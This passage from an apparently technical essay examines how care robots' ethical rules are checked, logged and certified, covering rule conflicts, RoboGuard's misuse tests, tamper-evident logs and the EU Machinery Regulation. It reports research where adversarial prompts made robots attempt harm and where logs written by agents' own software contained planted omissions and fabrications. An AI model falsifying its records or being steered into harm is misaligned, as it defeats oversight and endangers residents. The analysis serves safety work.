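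| Redundancy | Removing the rule would change nothing | Two other rules together already require the same action |
| Excessive restriction | The rules prevent something the robot must be able to do | The robot can never call help for an unconscious person |
| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do a known harm | No rule stops it reading medical data to a visitor |

Here is a conflict between two rules that both look reasonable:

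```
F1  when PersonFalls then CallForHelp within 2 minutes
F2  when PersonFalls and personRefuses
    then not CallForHelp within 10 minutes
```

Suppose a resident falls at 14:00 and tells the robot not to call anyone. F1 requires a call by 14:02, while F2 forbids one until 14:10, so the robot breaks a rule whatever it does. A test in which nobody refuses help would never reveal this. One repair is to replace both rules with a single rule that has exceptions:

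```
F3  when PersonFalls then CallForHelp within 2 minutes
    unless personRefuses then AskAgain within 2 minutes
    unless headInjurySuspected then CallForHelp within 2 minutes
```

The last exception that applies takes priority. If she refuses and seems unhurt, the robot asks again. If she may have hit her head, it calls despite her refusal.

Deleting the last line would also remove the conflict, and her refusal would then always take priority. The software can confirm that both versions are consistent, but it can't determine which is better, so people have to choose. The resident has the best claim to decide how much her refusal counts, a clinician can say which signs suggest a head injury, and the care home needs advice on its legal duties.

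Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, found a similar clash in a body sensor network. A patient switches from full to partial monitoring during outdoor tracking. One rule requires the system to continue and another requires it to stop, so the controller gets stuck. The team leaves such trade-offs to negotiation among the people affected, within fixed limits on safety. However, Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that collecting people's values is not enough to guarantee that an ethical system is correct, since some dilemmas have no agreed solution.

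Deadlines create conflicts that are hard to find by reading the rules. Calinescu and colleagues describe a home-care robot that must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm, but must not call for several minutes after a fall if the person does not assent. (The ban lasts four minutes in the paper's table and three in its text.) If the alarm sounds half a minute after the fall, the deadline passes while the ban is still in force. Calinescu and colleagues shorten the ban to one minute.

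That repair seems to leave a gap. Suppose the alarm sounds at 14:00 and the robot has until 14:02 to call, but hasn't done so by 14:01:30. The person then falls and refuses help, so the new ban runs until 14:02:30 and the robot misses the deadline. The robot could avoid this by calling as soon as the alarm sounds, or by giving the alarm priority over the ban. Calinescu and colleagues include that priority when they describe the running robot, but it isn't in the printed rules.

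### What the tools found

Two main tools check SLEEC rules. One translates them into a process algebra, a formal language for events and the passage of time, and compares them in pairs for conflicts and redundancy. The other, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the whole set into logic and can find all four kinds of fault. To find insufficiency and excessive restriction, it needs people to list the harms the rules should prevent and the tasks the robot must still be able to do, so it can't detect a harm that nobody listed.

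*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a doctor and two engineers, wrote 233 rules. The tool found 40 faults, about one for every six rules. The total doesn't separate dangerous conflicts from harmless redundancy, but it suggests that careful people from several professions routinely write rules that don't fit together.

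The process-algebra tool reports a conflict as a list of events. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) gives an example in which one rule requires a call within two minutes of a fall and another forbids it when the emergency is minor. The tool's output lists the fall, the emergency level and a series of clock ticks. Few lawyers would know how to use such a list, so the team added a language model that explains the conflict and suggests repairs. In a trial with two small groups of experts, each group fixed two of four faults in 25 minutes without the language model. With it, both groups fixed all four, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in 25. Participants reported some syntax errors in the model's output.

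The standard tools also ignore what the words in the rules mean. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) give the example of two rules that require a robot to mute notifications and to send the user a warning when its battery is low. A muted robot can't deliver a warning, but the tools treat "MuteNotifications" and "SendUserWarning" as unrelated symbols and find no conflict. Feng and colleagues ask a language model which actions contradict each other, discard logically inconsistent answers and have people review the rest. They also advise fixing conflicts first, because the search for other faults skips any situation in which the rules already conflict.

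Even if the rules are consistent, the robot may not obey them. Calinescu and colleagues use software to check a model of the robot's design against the rules. In one design they describe, the robot finishes its current task before it responds to an emergency. The software found a sequence in which someone fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot called for help after five minutes, although the rule allowed only four. Engineers can correct such a design before they build anything.

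### The condition on RoboGuard's theorem

RoboGuard's logic stage checks each plan against constraints that a language model wrote. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the logic stage returns a plan that satisfies the constraints, whatever the robot proposes. The proof relies on an exact match between the actions in a plan and the terms in the logic, which lets software trace any plan step by step.

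In the theorem, a plan is "safe" if it satisfies the constraints that the model generated. If the model generated none, every plan would count as safe. The constraints must also be consistent, because no plan can satisfy a contradiction.

The team's own experiments show how much depends on this condition. In simulated tests of deliberate misuse in an office building, 4.3% of attempts to make the robot do harm succeeded. Removing the language model's step-by-step reasoning raised the figure to 12.8%, and also making its output more random raised it to 25.7%. The theorem applied equally to all three versions. Ravichandran and colleagues trace the failures to missing or inappropriate constraints. Some trials, for example, required the model to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon.

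The constraints also depend on the robot's map. In one physical test, the team told the robot to find a person and run into them. The map showed nobody at first, so the model wrote no constraint. It added one when the robot detected someone, and the logic stage blocked the collision. If the robot had failed to detect the person, there would have been no constraint to enforce. Likewise, a wet floor missing from the map gives the model no basis for closing the corridor to a robot carrying tea.

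### How far ahead a robot can look

Proofs take much longer as the number of tasks grows. Dennis and colleagues don't report the size of their models, but Bremner and colleagues do. With two tasks to choose from, their model had 1,192 states, and the software checked each property in under a minute. With three tasks, they abandoned the check after a week. After they ruled out circular preferences, the three-task model had 1,708,076 states, and each property took 64 to 76 hours to check.

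The growth comes from the module comparing each pair of tasks on five measures. Three of the measures have three possible results and the other two have two, so each pair has up to 108 combinations of results. Two tasks form one pair and three tasks form three pairs, so adding a third task raises the maximum from 108 combinations to about 1.3 million. Four tasks form six pairs, which gives more than a trillion combinations before any assumptions rule some out.

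Engineers can run a three-day proof before delivery, so it doesn't delay the robot. Evaluating consequences at run time does. The engine that Dennis and colleagues verified judges one action at a time, and they point out that it can't recognise an action that will leave the robot with only unethical options afterwards. It could if it looked further ahead, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. Winfield's e-puck simulated about 30 actions at roughly 17 milliseconds each. Even if a longer sequence took no longer to simulate, checking every one would take this long:

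| Actions ahead | Sequences | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 seconds |
| 2 | 900 | 15 seconds |
| 3 | 27,000 | about 8 minutes |
| 4 | 810,000 | nearly 4 hours |

A computer 30 times as fast would let the robot look only one action further ahead in the same time. Each person who might react in two ways also doubles the number of outcomes.

A robot with a deadline therefore has to skip some possibilities. It might look only a step or two ahead, or simulate only a small sample of options. A proof that it picks the best option then applies only to the options it examined, and one it skipped may be safer.

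Fixed rules avoid most of this computation while the robot is operating, because people have thought through the consequences beforehand. SLEEC@run.time's rule engine also slows down as clauses are added, but far less steeply.

### When part of the checker is a learned model

The proofs about decision logic and RoboGuard's constraints don't extend to a neural network that supplies the facts. Engineers can't test a camera model on every possible image. Even a black-and-white image of ten pixels by ten has about 10³⁰ possible versions, and checking a billion a second would take some 40 trillion years. Mathematical methods that cover many inputs at once could reduce the work, but they require an exact definition of the property to be proved, and nobody has one, in pixels, for a resident whose hands are shaking.

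For that part of the checker, engineers have to rely on measured error rates. If a model recognises a tremor in 98% of the residents who have one, a robot with flawless rules will still treat one in 50 as steady-handed and give that person an open cup. The measured rate may not hold in a dimmer room or for a kind of tremor missing from the test.

Engineers can monitor some of the assumptions behind a proof. Bremner and colleagues describe a method for turning these assumptions into a run-time monitor, which reacts when the world no longer matches the model. For example, a tea robot could compare two thermometers and put the cup down if their readings differ. Monitoring is harder when a language model has left a constraint off the list. The robot's plan satisfies every listed constraint, so a monitor that checks for violations won't detect the omission.

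## What a log can establish after an accident

When a robot scalds a resident, investigators need to know what went wrong. A sensor may have given a false reading, the software may have drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct one, the rules may have had a gap, or somebody may have used the robot in a way its makers ruled out. Investigators can't distinguish these causes using a proof about the decision logic that was completed before delivery, so they have to rely on witnesses and on whatever the robot recorded at the time.

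### The draft standard for an ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, argued in 2017 that every robot should carry an ethical black box. Five years later, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a draft standard for one. The log it describes is plain text and has three parts:

- one record about the robot, with its name, its manufacturer and the contact details of the person responsible for it;
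- one record about the log itself, with the number of entries and the dates of the oldest and newest;
- a long series of robot data records, each with a date, a time in milliseconds and a checksum.

Each item in a robot data record has a four-letter label. For example, actD marks the position the software demanded from a motor, and actV marks the position the motor reached. Other labels cover temperature, sound clips, camera images and commands from the user. decC marks a code for the robot's decision and a reason. In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot logs decision 0020, "obstacle detected", with the readings of its eight infrared sensors.

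The only compulsory fields in the draft's robot data records are the robot's clock time and the checksum, so a robot could comply without recording any decisions. Manufacturers or operators also choose what the decision codes mean, so investigators would need their list of meanings to read the codes.

The draft suggests recording data from motors and short-range sensors every 2 seconds, camera images every 10 seconds or less often, and commands as they arrive. During a handover, a cup could tip and empty in the 2 seconds between motor and sensor entries.

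### One veto, written out

Charisi and colleagues propose recording the internal states of an ethical governor, so that investigators can find out why it made a wrong decision. The draft standard has no fields for beliefs, rules or rejected alternatives, but manufacturers can define up to 99 of their own. With those additions, an entry for a veto under the SLEEC tea rule might read:

```
ENTRY            4217
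DECIDED          2026-10-05 15:04:12.380   WRITTEN 15:04:15.200
INSTRUCTION      "Bring me some hot tea" (resident 12, spoken, 15:01:40)
PLANNED ACTION   hand open cup to resident 12
INPUTS           tea 71 °C               (cup thermometer, 0.2 s old)
                 cup open, 85% full      (camera, 0.3 s old)
                 hands move 14 mm, 5 Hz  (camera, 0.4 s old)
                 no limit on hot drinks  (care record, read 15:01:44)
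BELIEFS          asked for hot tea: true
                 hands shaking: true (probability 0.93, cut-off 0.80)
                 has refused the lid: not yet asked
                 nurse has ruled out hot drinks: false
RULE APPLIED     T1, first exception: hand her a cup with a lid
RESULT           veto
ALTERNATIVES     open cup, half full: rejected, no lid
                 open cup, cooled ten minutes: rejected, no lid
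                 cup with a lid: chosen
ACTION TAKEN     kept cup on tray; offered lid at 15:04:15.000
VERSIONS         rules 3.2, tremor model 1.8, planner 5.0.1
PREVIOUS DIGEST  9c41...e07a
```

The entry keeps readings, beliefs and rules on separate lines because each can fail on its own. If the tea was really at 90 °C, the thermometer was wrong. If the camera measured a tremor but the entry recorded "hands shaking" as false, investigators would look at the tremor model and its cut-off. If every belief was right and the robot still handed over an open cup, they would examine the rule and the software that applied it. An entry that contained only "veto, rule T1" would not let investigators tell these failures apart.

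### How much to keep

The next table gives the estimated storage needed for each kind of data. The estimates are for a seven-joint arm that logs each joint's demanded and measured position, speed and torque, and one camera that records compressed video at 4 megabits per second.

| Data | How often | Storage per day |
|---|---|---|
| Motor and sensor records, as in the draft | every 2 seconds | 9 MB |
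| Camera images, at the size in the draft's example | every 10 seconds | 2.7 GB |
| All joint data | 1,000 times a second | 15 GB |
| Video from one camera | continuous | 43 GB |
| Decisions like the one above | 5,000 a day | about 5 MB |

A 256 GB memory card would fill with joint data and video in a little over four days, but it could hold 140 years of decisions at 5 MB a day. Recorders therefore use a rolling window, in which new data overwrite the oldest. The draft standard specifies a rolling window but no minimum period. Under it, decisions share storage with the other data, so the record of a veto is lost along with that day's video. It would be better to store decisions separately and to keep the video and joint data recorded in the minute before and the minute after each veto, hard stop or alarm, although those recordings would cover only events the robot detects.

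Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments*, describe a recorder for robots that move beds and trolleys around hospitals. It can drop readings that have barely changed, and it is due to copy its data to a server when the robot returns to its charger. Dropping readings saves space, but an investigator who finds a gap has to work out whether nothing changed or the sensor failed. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) warns developers that heavy logging can slow the robot down and that sparse logging gives an incomplete account of what it did.

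Vehicle recorders also keep a rolling window of data, typically 17 to 25 hours in aircraft and as little as 30 seconds in car crash recorders (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020, *Robot Accident Investigation*). UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver steering, instead requires a recorder that logs events, such as the system switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over, or the start of an emergency manoeuvre. This log helps investigators establish whether the person or the software was driving. A care robot needs a similar log to show whether the robot, the resident or a carer made a decision. However, a list of events leaves out the software's model of its surroundings, which investigators needed to explain the Uber crash in Tempe.

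### Mock accidents

Winfield's group has practised investigating accidents with social robots before serious ones become common. The group began with an invented case on paper. Rose, an elderly woman, falls from a chair while reaching for a high cupboard, and her care robot doesn't call for help. Its log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the sensors in her home, that its cameras were producing faulty data, and that it asked Rose aloud for help with the connection.

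The rest of the evidence comes from people. The cleaner mentions that she wipes the robot with disinfectant, which has probably damaged its sensors. The paramedics judge that Rose was too weak to make herself heard from more than two metres away. The investigators also learn that she had not put on her alarm bracelet. They link these facts by asking whether each event would have happened without the one before it, and conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. The team invented both the accident and the evidence, so the case illustrates the method but does not test it.

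*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident the group later staged with real equipment. In February 2024, volunteers acted out a scene in a mock warehouse. "Paul", who wore a powered exoskeleton, scuffled with his co-worker "Mike", who fell. Paul went back to lifting boxes alone and was later found unconscious on the floor. Others played two managers, a paramedic and the manufacturer's expert. Two investigators, who knew only the type of robot involved, then interviewed everyone and read the log. The recorder saved 12 values a second, including the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

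| Question | What the log contained | What people added |
|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | No arm movement, but the muscle sensor data were missing | Paul and Mike gave conflicting accounts |
| Why did Paul drop the box? | Every value fell to zero at the time of his fall | Paul felt the exoskeleton stop responding, and the paramedic found it stiff |
| Why was he working alone? | Nothing | He had ignored advice to take a break and had not waited for a supervisor |

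The investigators could not answer the first question with any confidence. A fault on the day had stopped the recorder from capturing data from the muscle sensors, which might have shown whether Paul tried to push. They were rightly confident about the second question, because the team had deliberately disconnected the power.

Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss, but they also report that an all-zero record could equally come from a faulty recorder. They recommend a regular "heartbeat" entry that means only that the robot is on and working. The paramedic's account of the stiff arm probably did more to identify the cause of the zeros than they acknowledge.

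The investigators said afterwards that they would have asked better questions if they had read the log first. But they also thought this would be risky, because a log is persuasive and covers only part of what happened. They found the muscle and control data hard to interpret and wanted a tool that could replay it. A nurse reading a robot's log would probably need such a tool even more.

### What a hash chain proves

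The draft standard's checksum detects accidental damage to a record, but a manufacturer or care home with something to hide could edit the record and recalculate the checksum.

A hash chain makes tampering easier to detect. It uses a cryptographic digest, a short code calculated from a piece of data, which changes if even one character changes. Each entry includes the digest of the entry before it:

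digest of entry n = H(contents of entry n, digest of entry n − 1)

H is the function that calculates the digest. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording what AI agents do, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

If someone edits entry 4217 so that the veto becomes an approval, its digest no longer matches the one stored in entry 4218. The forger can correct 4218, but then 4219 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Recalculating 10,000 entries takes a computer about half a second, so the chain alone won't stop a forger who controls the recorder. Someone else has to hold a recent digest. If the care home sends the latest one to a regulator every hour, a forged chain will no longer match the regulator's copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that readers of a log kept entirely within an operator's own systems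 still have to trust the operator.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested tamper detection on a log of 10,000 simulated actions by a software agent, with each entry holding the digest of the one before it. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions. The chain of digests alone exposed nine of the ten changes. It missed the change to the last entry because no later entry held that entry's digest. Sealing the entries in batches of 100, each with its own digest, exposed all ten. Publishing the digests also exposed an internally consistent second version of the log.

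A chain also fixes the order of the entries, which times alone may not. In the draft standard's example log, someone tells the robot to halt and about 12 seconds later tells it to run, but both entries carry the same time, presumably through a copying mistake. An investigator could not tell from the times alone which command came first.

### What a hash chain can't prove

The chain preserves a false thermometer reading just as it would a correct one. It also shows no gap if the robot never sends an entry to the recorder, because each recorded entry still matches the one before. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system is not meant to show that a log is complete.

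Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of an office agent whose signed log passes every test but lists three emails when the mail server delivered four. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in logs that the agents' own software had written. A hash chain detected none of them, but a separate log kept outside that software detected all 28. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen software frameworks for AI agents and found that in all of them, only the program running the agent wrote the agent's record. The best readers noticed only half of the alterations to such records.

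A robot's log needs to be checked against records made by other devices. The arm's own controller could log the movements it measured, the care home's call system could log alarms, and a separate thermometer could log the tea's temperature. Investigators could then compare each of these records with the robot's log and look for events that appear in only one of the two.

Zhao shows that disproving a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. Suppose a care home claims that its robot never gives an open cup to a resident with a tremor unless she agrees. One proven exception would disprove this. To support it, an auditor would need evidence of every handover, including any that the robot didn't log. The log also doesn't show what the resident understood, because an entry that reads "resident agreed" is only the robot's own record of a spoken yes.

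### Writing before acting

Saving each entry before the robot acts is one way to prevent gaps in the log. The sample entry would then have to be split in two, one for the decision and one for what the robot did. If the power fails between them, investigators will know that the robot was about to offer a lid, but not whether it did.

Bindschaedler and colleagues report that preparing and chaining an entry typically took 48 microseconds on an ordinary computer. About one entry in a hundred took 4 milliseconds because the software was sealing a batch, or 30 milliseconds if it also signed the batch for publication. They give no separate figure for how long the storage takes to confirm a save, which could add much more time.

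The typical time to write a log entry would fit within the 300 microseconds available to an outside program controlling Franka's arm, but if one entry in a hundred were slow, the program would overrun that limit ten times a second. During a 30-millisecond wait, a person and a robot approaching each other at 2.6 metres per second would move 8 centimetres closer. A robot should therefore brake before it logs, but it can easily wait for the log entry before handing over a cup or reading out medical data.

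The draft standard would not allow even that wait. It requires data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot. This keeps a full memory card from stopping the robot, but it also means that the robot can go on acting for days after the recorder fails without anyone knowing.

A robot that can't write its log should refuse optional actions that are hard to undo, such as serving an open cup of hot tea, and tell a carer about the fault. It should still stop for people, finish lowering a resident into her chair and call for help if she falls, because people's safety matters more than the record. Mitrevski and colleagues give their recorder its own power supply, so it can at least keep recording when the robot's battery fails.

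### Whether the recorded reason is the real one

When explicit rules produce a veto, the rule in the log is the cause, because the software calculated the veto from that rule. The log may contain a fluent explanation that had little to do with the decision if an AI model made it.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied the link between explanations and driving in Alpamayo, a family of driving models that write out their reasoning before they choose a path. They compared a model before and after training that rewarded better driving. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the explanation had changed and whether it matched the picture. The model's steering improved most reliably when its explanation improved too, but its driving often improved when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. The researchers describe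 the link as weak and inconclusive, which seems fair given that they studied one family of models and 200 scenes.

A more direct test is to change the supposed reason. If a car's model gives a fallen tree as its reason for changing lane, researchers can edit the tree out of the image. If the model still changes lane, the tree wasn't the reason. Foutter and colleagues ran tests of this kind with edited images and found that a model they had trained to give consistent explanations was 1.6 times as responsive to the changes as a leading model. They accept that consistency is not proof, because something else may still determine the model's action.

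After an accident with the tea, investigators could run the same test by editing the image so that the resident's hands look steady. A log that holds only the explanation would not be enough for this, because they would need the exact image, the full prompt and the same version of the model, which the company may have withdrawn by then.

*Do What You Say* (2025) describes a different mismatch, between a robot model's written plan and the outcome of its actions, which is easier to investigate. If the plan is "put the cup on the table" and the joint data show the arm moving towards the resident's lap, an investigator can see that the two disagree without knowing what caused the movement. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log, partly because it varies between versions and may contain private information. It would be more useful to keep the reasoning and label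 it as the model's explanation, so that nobody mistakes it for the cause.

### Who may read the log

A recorder that captures an image every 10 seconds produces 8,640 pictures a day of someone's home. Some will show the resident undressing, or visitors who never agreed to be recorded. Even the short log entry about the tea reveals a tremor and part of her care record.

Encryption can limit what each reader learns. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of every entry with its own key and put only digests in the chain. An investigator who needs three entries out of a thousand can receive only those three keys. Destroying the keys makes the contents unreadable without breaking the chain, so a care home can delete private data and still show that nobody altered the rest. But their software derives the keys for a batch from one master key. Anyone who obtains the master key can read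 the whole batch, and permanent deletion has to deal with that key too. They do not claim that their scheme satisfies European privacy law.

There is no technical way to decide who should get the keys to the log. Winfield and colleagues point out that after an accident like Rose's, her family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill. The resident has a strong claim to read entries about herself, or to let a relative read them. A manufacturer looking for a faulty motor needs data from the robot's joints, but rarely needs pictures of the resident's bedroom.

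The carers' position is more difficult. To encourage staff to speak openly, aviation rules separate safety investigations from blame and bar people from using information from a major accident inquiry to punish anyone or pursue legal claims. But people who want to keep moral judgement out of robots rely on records to hold someone responsible. If a manager can use the log to discipline a carer who overrode a veto, she may stop overriding vetoes even when the robot is wrong. Banning that use could mean that the resident's family never learns who made the decision. One compromise would be to give safety investigators the full log and require a court order before anyone uses it against an individual.

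### Hazards that leave no veto

Suppose two robots each attempt 100 harmful actions in a year. The first vetoes 95 of them and the second vetoes 20. If the care home logs only vetoes, a manager might easily prefer the second robot because it has fewer worrying entries, although it let through 80 harmful actions and the first let through five. Nobody can work out the miss rate from a log of vetoes, because it contains none of the misses.

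The robot therefore has to log the actions it allowed as well. These records take up little storage but are slow to review. If one action in a million is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no missed hazard. Investigators would do better to start from signs that something went wrong, such as an entry in the nurses' injury book, a call bell, a spill, or a sudden jerk in the arm's force readings during a handover, and then look up the robot's estimate of the situation at that moment. The care home could also run a slower, more careful check on the recorded scenes overnight and ask a person to review any case where its result differs from the robot's original decision.

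A log doesn't help investigators if the robot's sensors missed the event and nobody reports it. The log of Rose's robot contained no entry for her fall, and the investigators knew about it only because a neighbour had visited and found her on the floor.

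## Whether a robot that vetoes its own actions can be certified

A log helps after an accident, but a care home has to decide whether to use a robot before one happens. It can't repeat the manufacturer's tests, so it relies on a certificate. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) defines certification as an independent body's decision that a system complies with the regulations. They stress that this is a legal judgement, not a scientific one. A certified robot counts as safe enough to use, which is weaker than a guarantee that it is safe.

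### What a certifier asks for

Certifiers assess a robot's safety functions. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. An engineer who proposes one has to specify the hazard, the robot's response and how rarely the function will fail. An engineer can do this for "stop the arm before it hits someone" because the hazard and the response are clear, and anyone can tell whether the arm stopped in time.

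ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions in five performance levels by their rate of dangerous failures. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect people, even if no one is in the way at the time.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free testing needed | Time for one robot running non-stop |
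|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 hours | 3.4 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 1 million hours | 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 3 million hours | 342 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million hours | 3,420 years |

The last two columns assume that the manufacturer relies on testing alone and wants 95% confidence that the function meets the upper limit for its level. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). That chance falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so the test must run for about 3/λ hours. For a limit of one failure in a million hours, that is about three million hours. A thousand robots on daily eight-hour shifts would need just over a year to accumulate them. A single dangerous failure during the test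 would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours.

Engineers therefore calculate most of the failure rate from failure data for each component, allowing for whether a second channel takes over when the first fails and how many faults the self-tests catch. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard instead sets rules for how developers specify, write and test it.

Neither method suits a learned model, because it has no parts with known failure rates and nobody wrote its behaviour line by line from a specification. Its measured errors are also far too frequent. Suppose a model recognises a tremor in 98% of the residents who have one, and the robot serves ten such residents in an eight-hour shift. It will miss one tremor every five shifts on average, or 0.025 an hour, which is 25,000 times the upper limit for level d. Each miss gives a resident an open cup, even if an engineer could argue that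 the model hasn't failed because it is performing as well as it did in testing.

### A certified arm

Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) describes an industrial arm that works beside people without a fence. The arm lifts 5 kilograms, reaches 90 centimetres and moves at up to 10 metres per second. It detects moving objects within its range and adjusts its speed in response. According to the company, the arm has 47 safety functions, compared with 17 in the most widely used robots, and all 47 meet performance level d. SGS Fimko, a Finnish testing company, issued the certificate.

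At top speed the arm would cross its whole reach in 0.09 seconds, so safety depends heavily on detecting people early. The certificate is good evidence that engineers can make this detection reliable enough for an outside organization to accept.

The performance level applies to each function separately, so "level d" does not mean that the whole robot fails dangerously only once in a million hours. If all 47 functions were at the limit of level d and failed independently, the robot would have a dangerous failure about once every 21,000 hours, or nearly two and a half years of continuous running. In practice, the functions probably share parts, and some will be well within the limit. A failure also injures someone only if a person is in the way.

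Mantis Robotics markets the arm as "Physical AI", but does not say whether any of the 47 functions relies on a learned model. The protection it describes concerns distance and speed, the quantities on which supporters of a small safety monitor want to enforce limits. The certificate covers only the robot, so whoever installs the arm still has to assess the finished application, including the arm's tool and the people nearby.

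### Whether ethics can be a safety function

"Behave ethically" fails all three conditions, though narrower duties do better. It doesn't identify a hazard or a response, and nobody could count the failures without first agreeing on what the robot should have done. Experts asked about an elderly person's fourth glass of wine gave several different answers, so they would also count different numbers of failures.

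| Proposed function | Hazard | Response | Can anyone count the failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't release a cup above the temperature limit | A scald | Keep hold of the cup and return it to the tray | Yes, with an accurate thermometer |
| Don't read medical data aloud in front of visitors | A loss of privacy | Stay silent and offer to read it later | Yes, once somebody defines "in front of" |
| Let a competent adult decide about her own tea | Overriding her, or letting her come to harm | It depends on which of these is worse | Only where people agree about her competence |
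| Behave ethically | Any | Any | No |

Engineers could test a function that protects privacy, but the Machinery Regulation protects health and safety, so it gives a certifier no reason to require one. The regulation does extend a little beyond physical injury. Designers have to minimise the psychological stress on operators, and where relevant, a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour has to communicate to them what it is going to do and why. That comes close to the explanations that supporters of ethical rules want, but the duty is only to operators, and it is doubtful whether a resident counts as one.

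Consent is harder still, because it works as an exception to a safety function. Suppose the robot may exceed its temperature limit for a resident who understands the risk and wants her tea hotter. Her agreement then switches off the protection, so a certifier would have to hold everything that establishes her agreement to the same standard as the limit. Engineers can meet level d with a pair of thermometers, but they are very unlikely to meet it with a speech model that has to determine whether she understood the question and agreed.

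The practical course is for people to choose the limit and for engineers to certify the function that enforces it, as supporters of a small monitor propose. The certificate should not be taken as approval of the limit itself.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, points out that the Machinery Regulation doesn't use "robot" as a legal category. It covers robots as machinery, with some exclusions such as weapons and most road vehicles. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency.

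Annex III contains the mandatory requirements. Section 1.1.9, one of the two sections that matter most for run-time checks, deals with tampering. A machine must be able to identify, at any time, the installed software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, legitimate or not.

Section 1.2.1 deals with control systems and requires two kinds of record.

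| Record | Which machines | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after the machine is sold or put into service | All machines with control systems | Five years after the upload |
| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | Machines with fully or partly self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy | One year after collection |

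A recorder that overwrites its decisions every few days would not meet the one-year duty.

The European Union requires both records "exclusively" so that the manufacturer can demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. A resident's family therefore can't rely on this section to obtain the record of a scald, although a court or data protection law might give them access. If they start a claim after 18 months, the decision data may be gone. The duty also covers only safety-related decisions, so a robot could repeatedly refuse to read a resident her own medical data and keep no record.

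Section 1.2.1 adds that a self-evolving machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". This is easy to satisfy for an arm that moves boxes, but hard for a general-purpose humanoid. A manufacturer could define the task as "household work", but then it would have to assess the hazards of all household work. Fisher and colleagues observe that current certification usually assumes a machine's hazards are finite, can be identified beforehand, and won't change during its life. They doubt that this holds for complex autonomous systems.

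### Rules that change while the robot is in use

Under the regulation, the manufacturer also sets the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. The machine's design has to prevent such changes, so a warning in the manual is not enough.

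A nurse clearly must not be able to raise the tea's maximum temperature above the limit in the risk assessment, but she can presumably tell the robot to address a resident by her first name. Some changes between these two cases are harmful even though they look harmless.

Suppose the care home adds a courtesy to the hot-tea rule, so that the robot also offers a cup to any visitor present. SLEEC@run.time can load the new rule without a restart. Because the rule's exceptions are nested, putting the new line above the nurse's ban on hot drinks would make the ban apply only when the resident has a visitor. The wording of the ban would be unchanged, and someone reading only the new line would see nothing wrong. A preference for silence during exercise could cause similar harm if it also muted the fall alarm.

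So the manufacturer has to check the whole rule set after each change. One workable design has two layers. Only the manufacturer can change the lower layer, which holds the temperature limit, the speed limits and the duty to call for help. Staff can edit the preferences and routines in the upper layer, within ranges the manufacturer has tested. Software checks every new version and blocks any that conflicts with the lower layer. This keeps much of the flexibility that supporters of SLEEC rules value, but a care home could no longer fix a dangerous rule on its own the day it finds the fault.

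Other designs fit less well. Ramanayake and Nallur's governor lets a care home adjust how much risk the robot will take. Raising that setting is almost by definition a change that could create a hazard, unless a separate limit caps the result. RoboGuard has a language model write new constraints for each map, so the machine generates its own rules on site, and the model sometimes leaves one out. A manufacturer that relied on those constraints alone for protection would struggle to show that the machine can't weaken its own rules.

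The ban on rule changes applies to the machine and its operators. A manufacturer can still issue a new rule set, as long as it keeps the version history and the machine still meets every other requirement.

### When an outside assessor has to look

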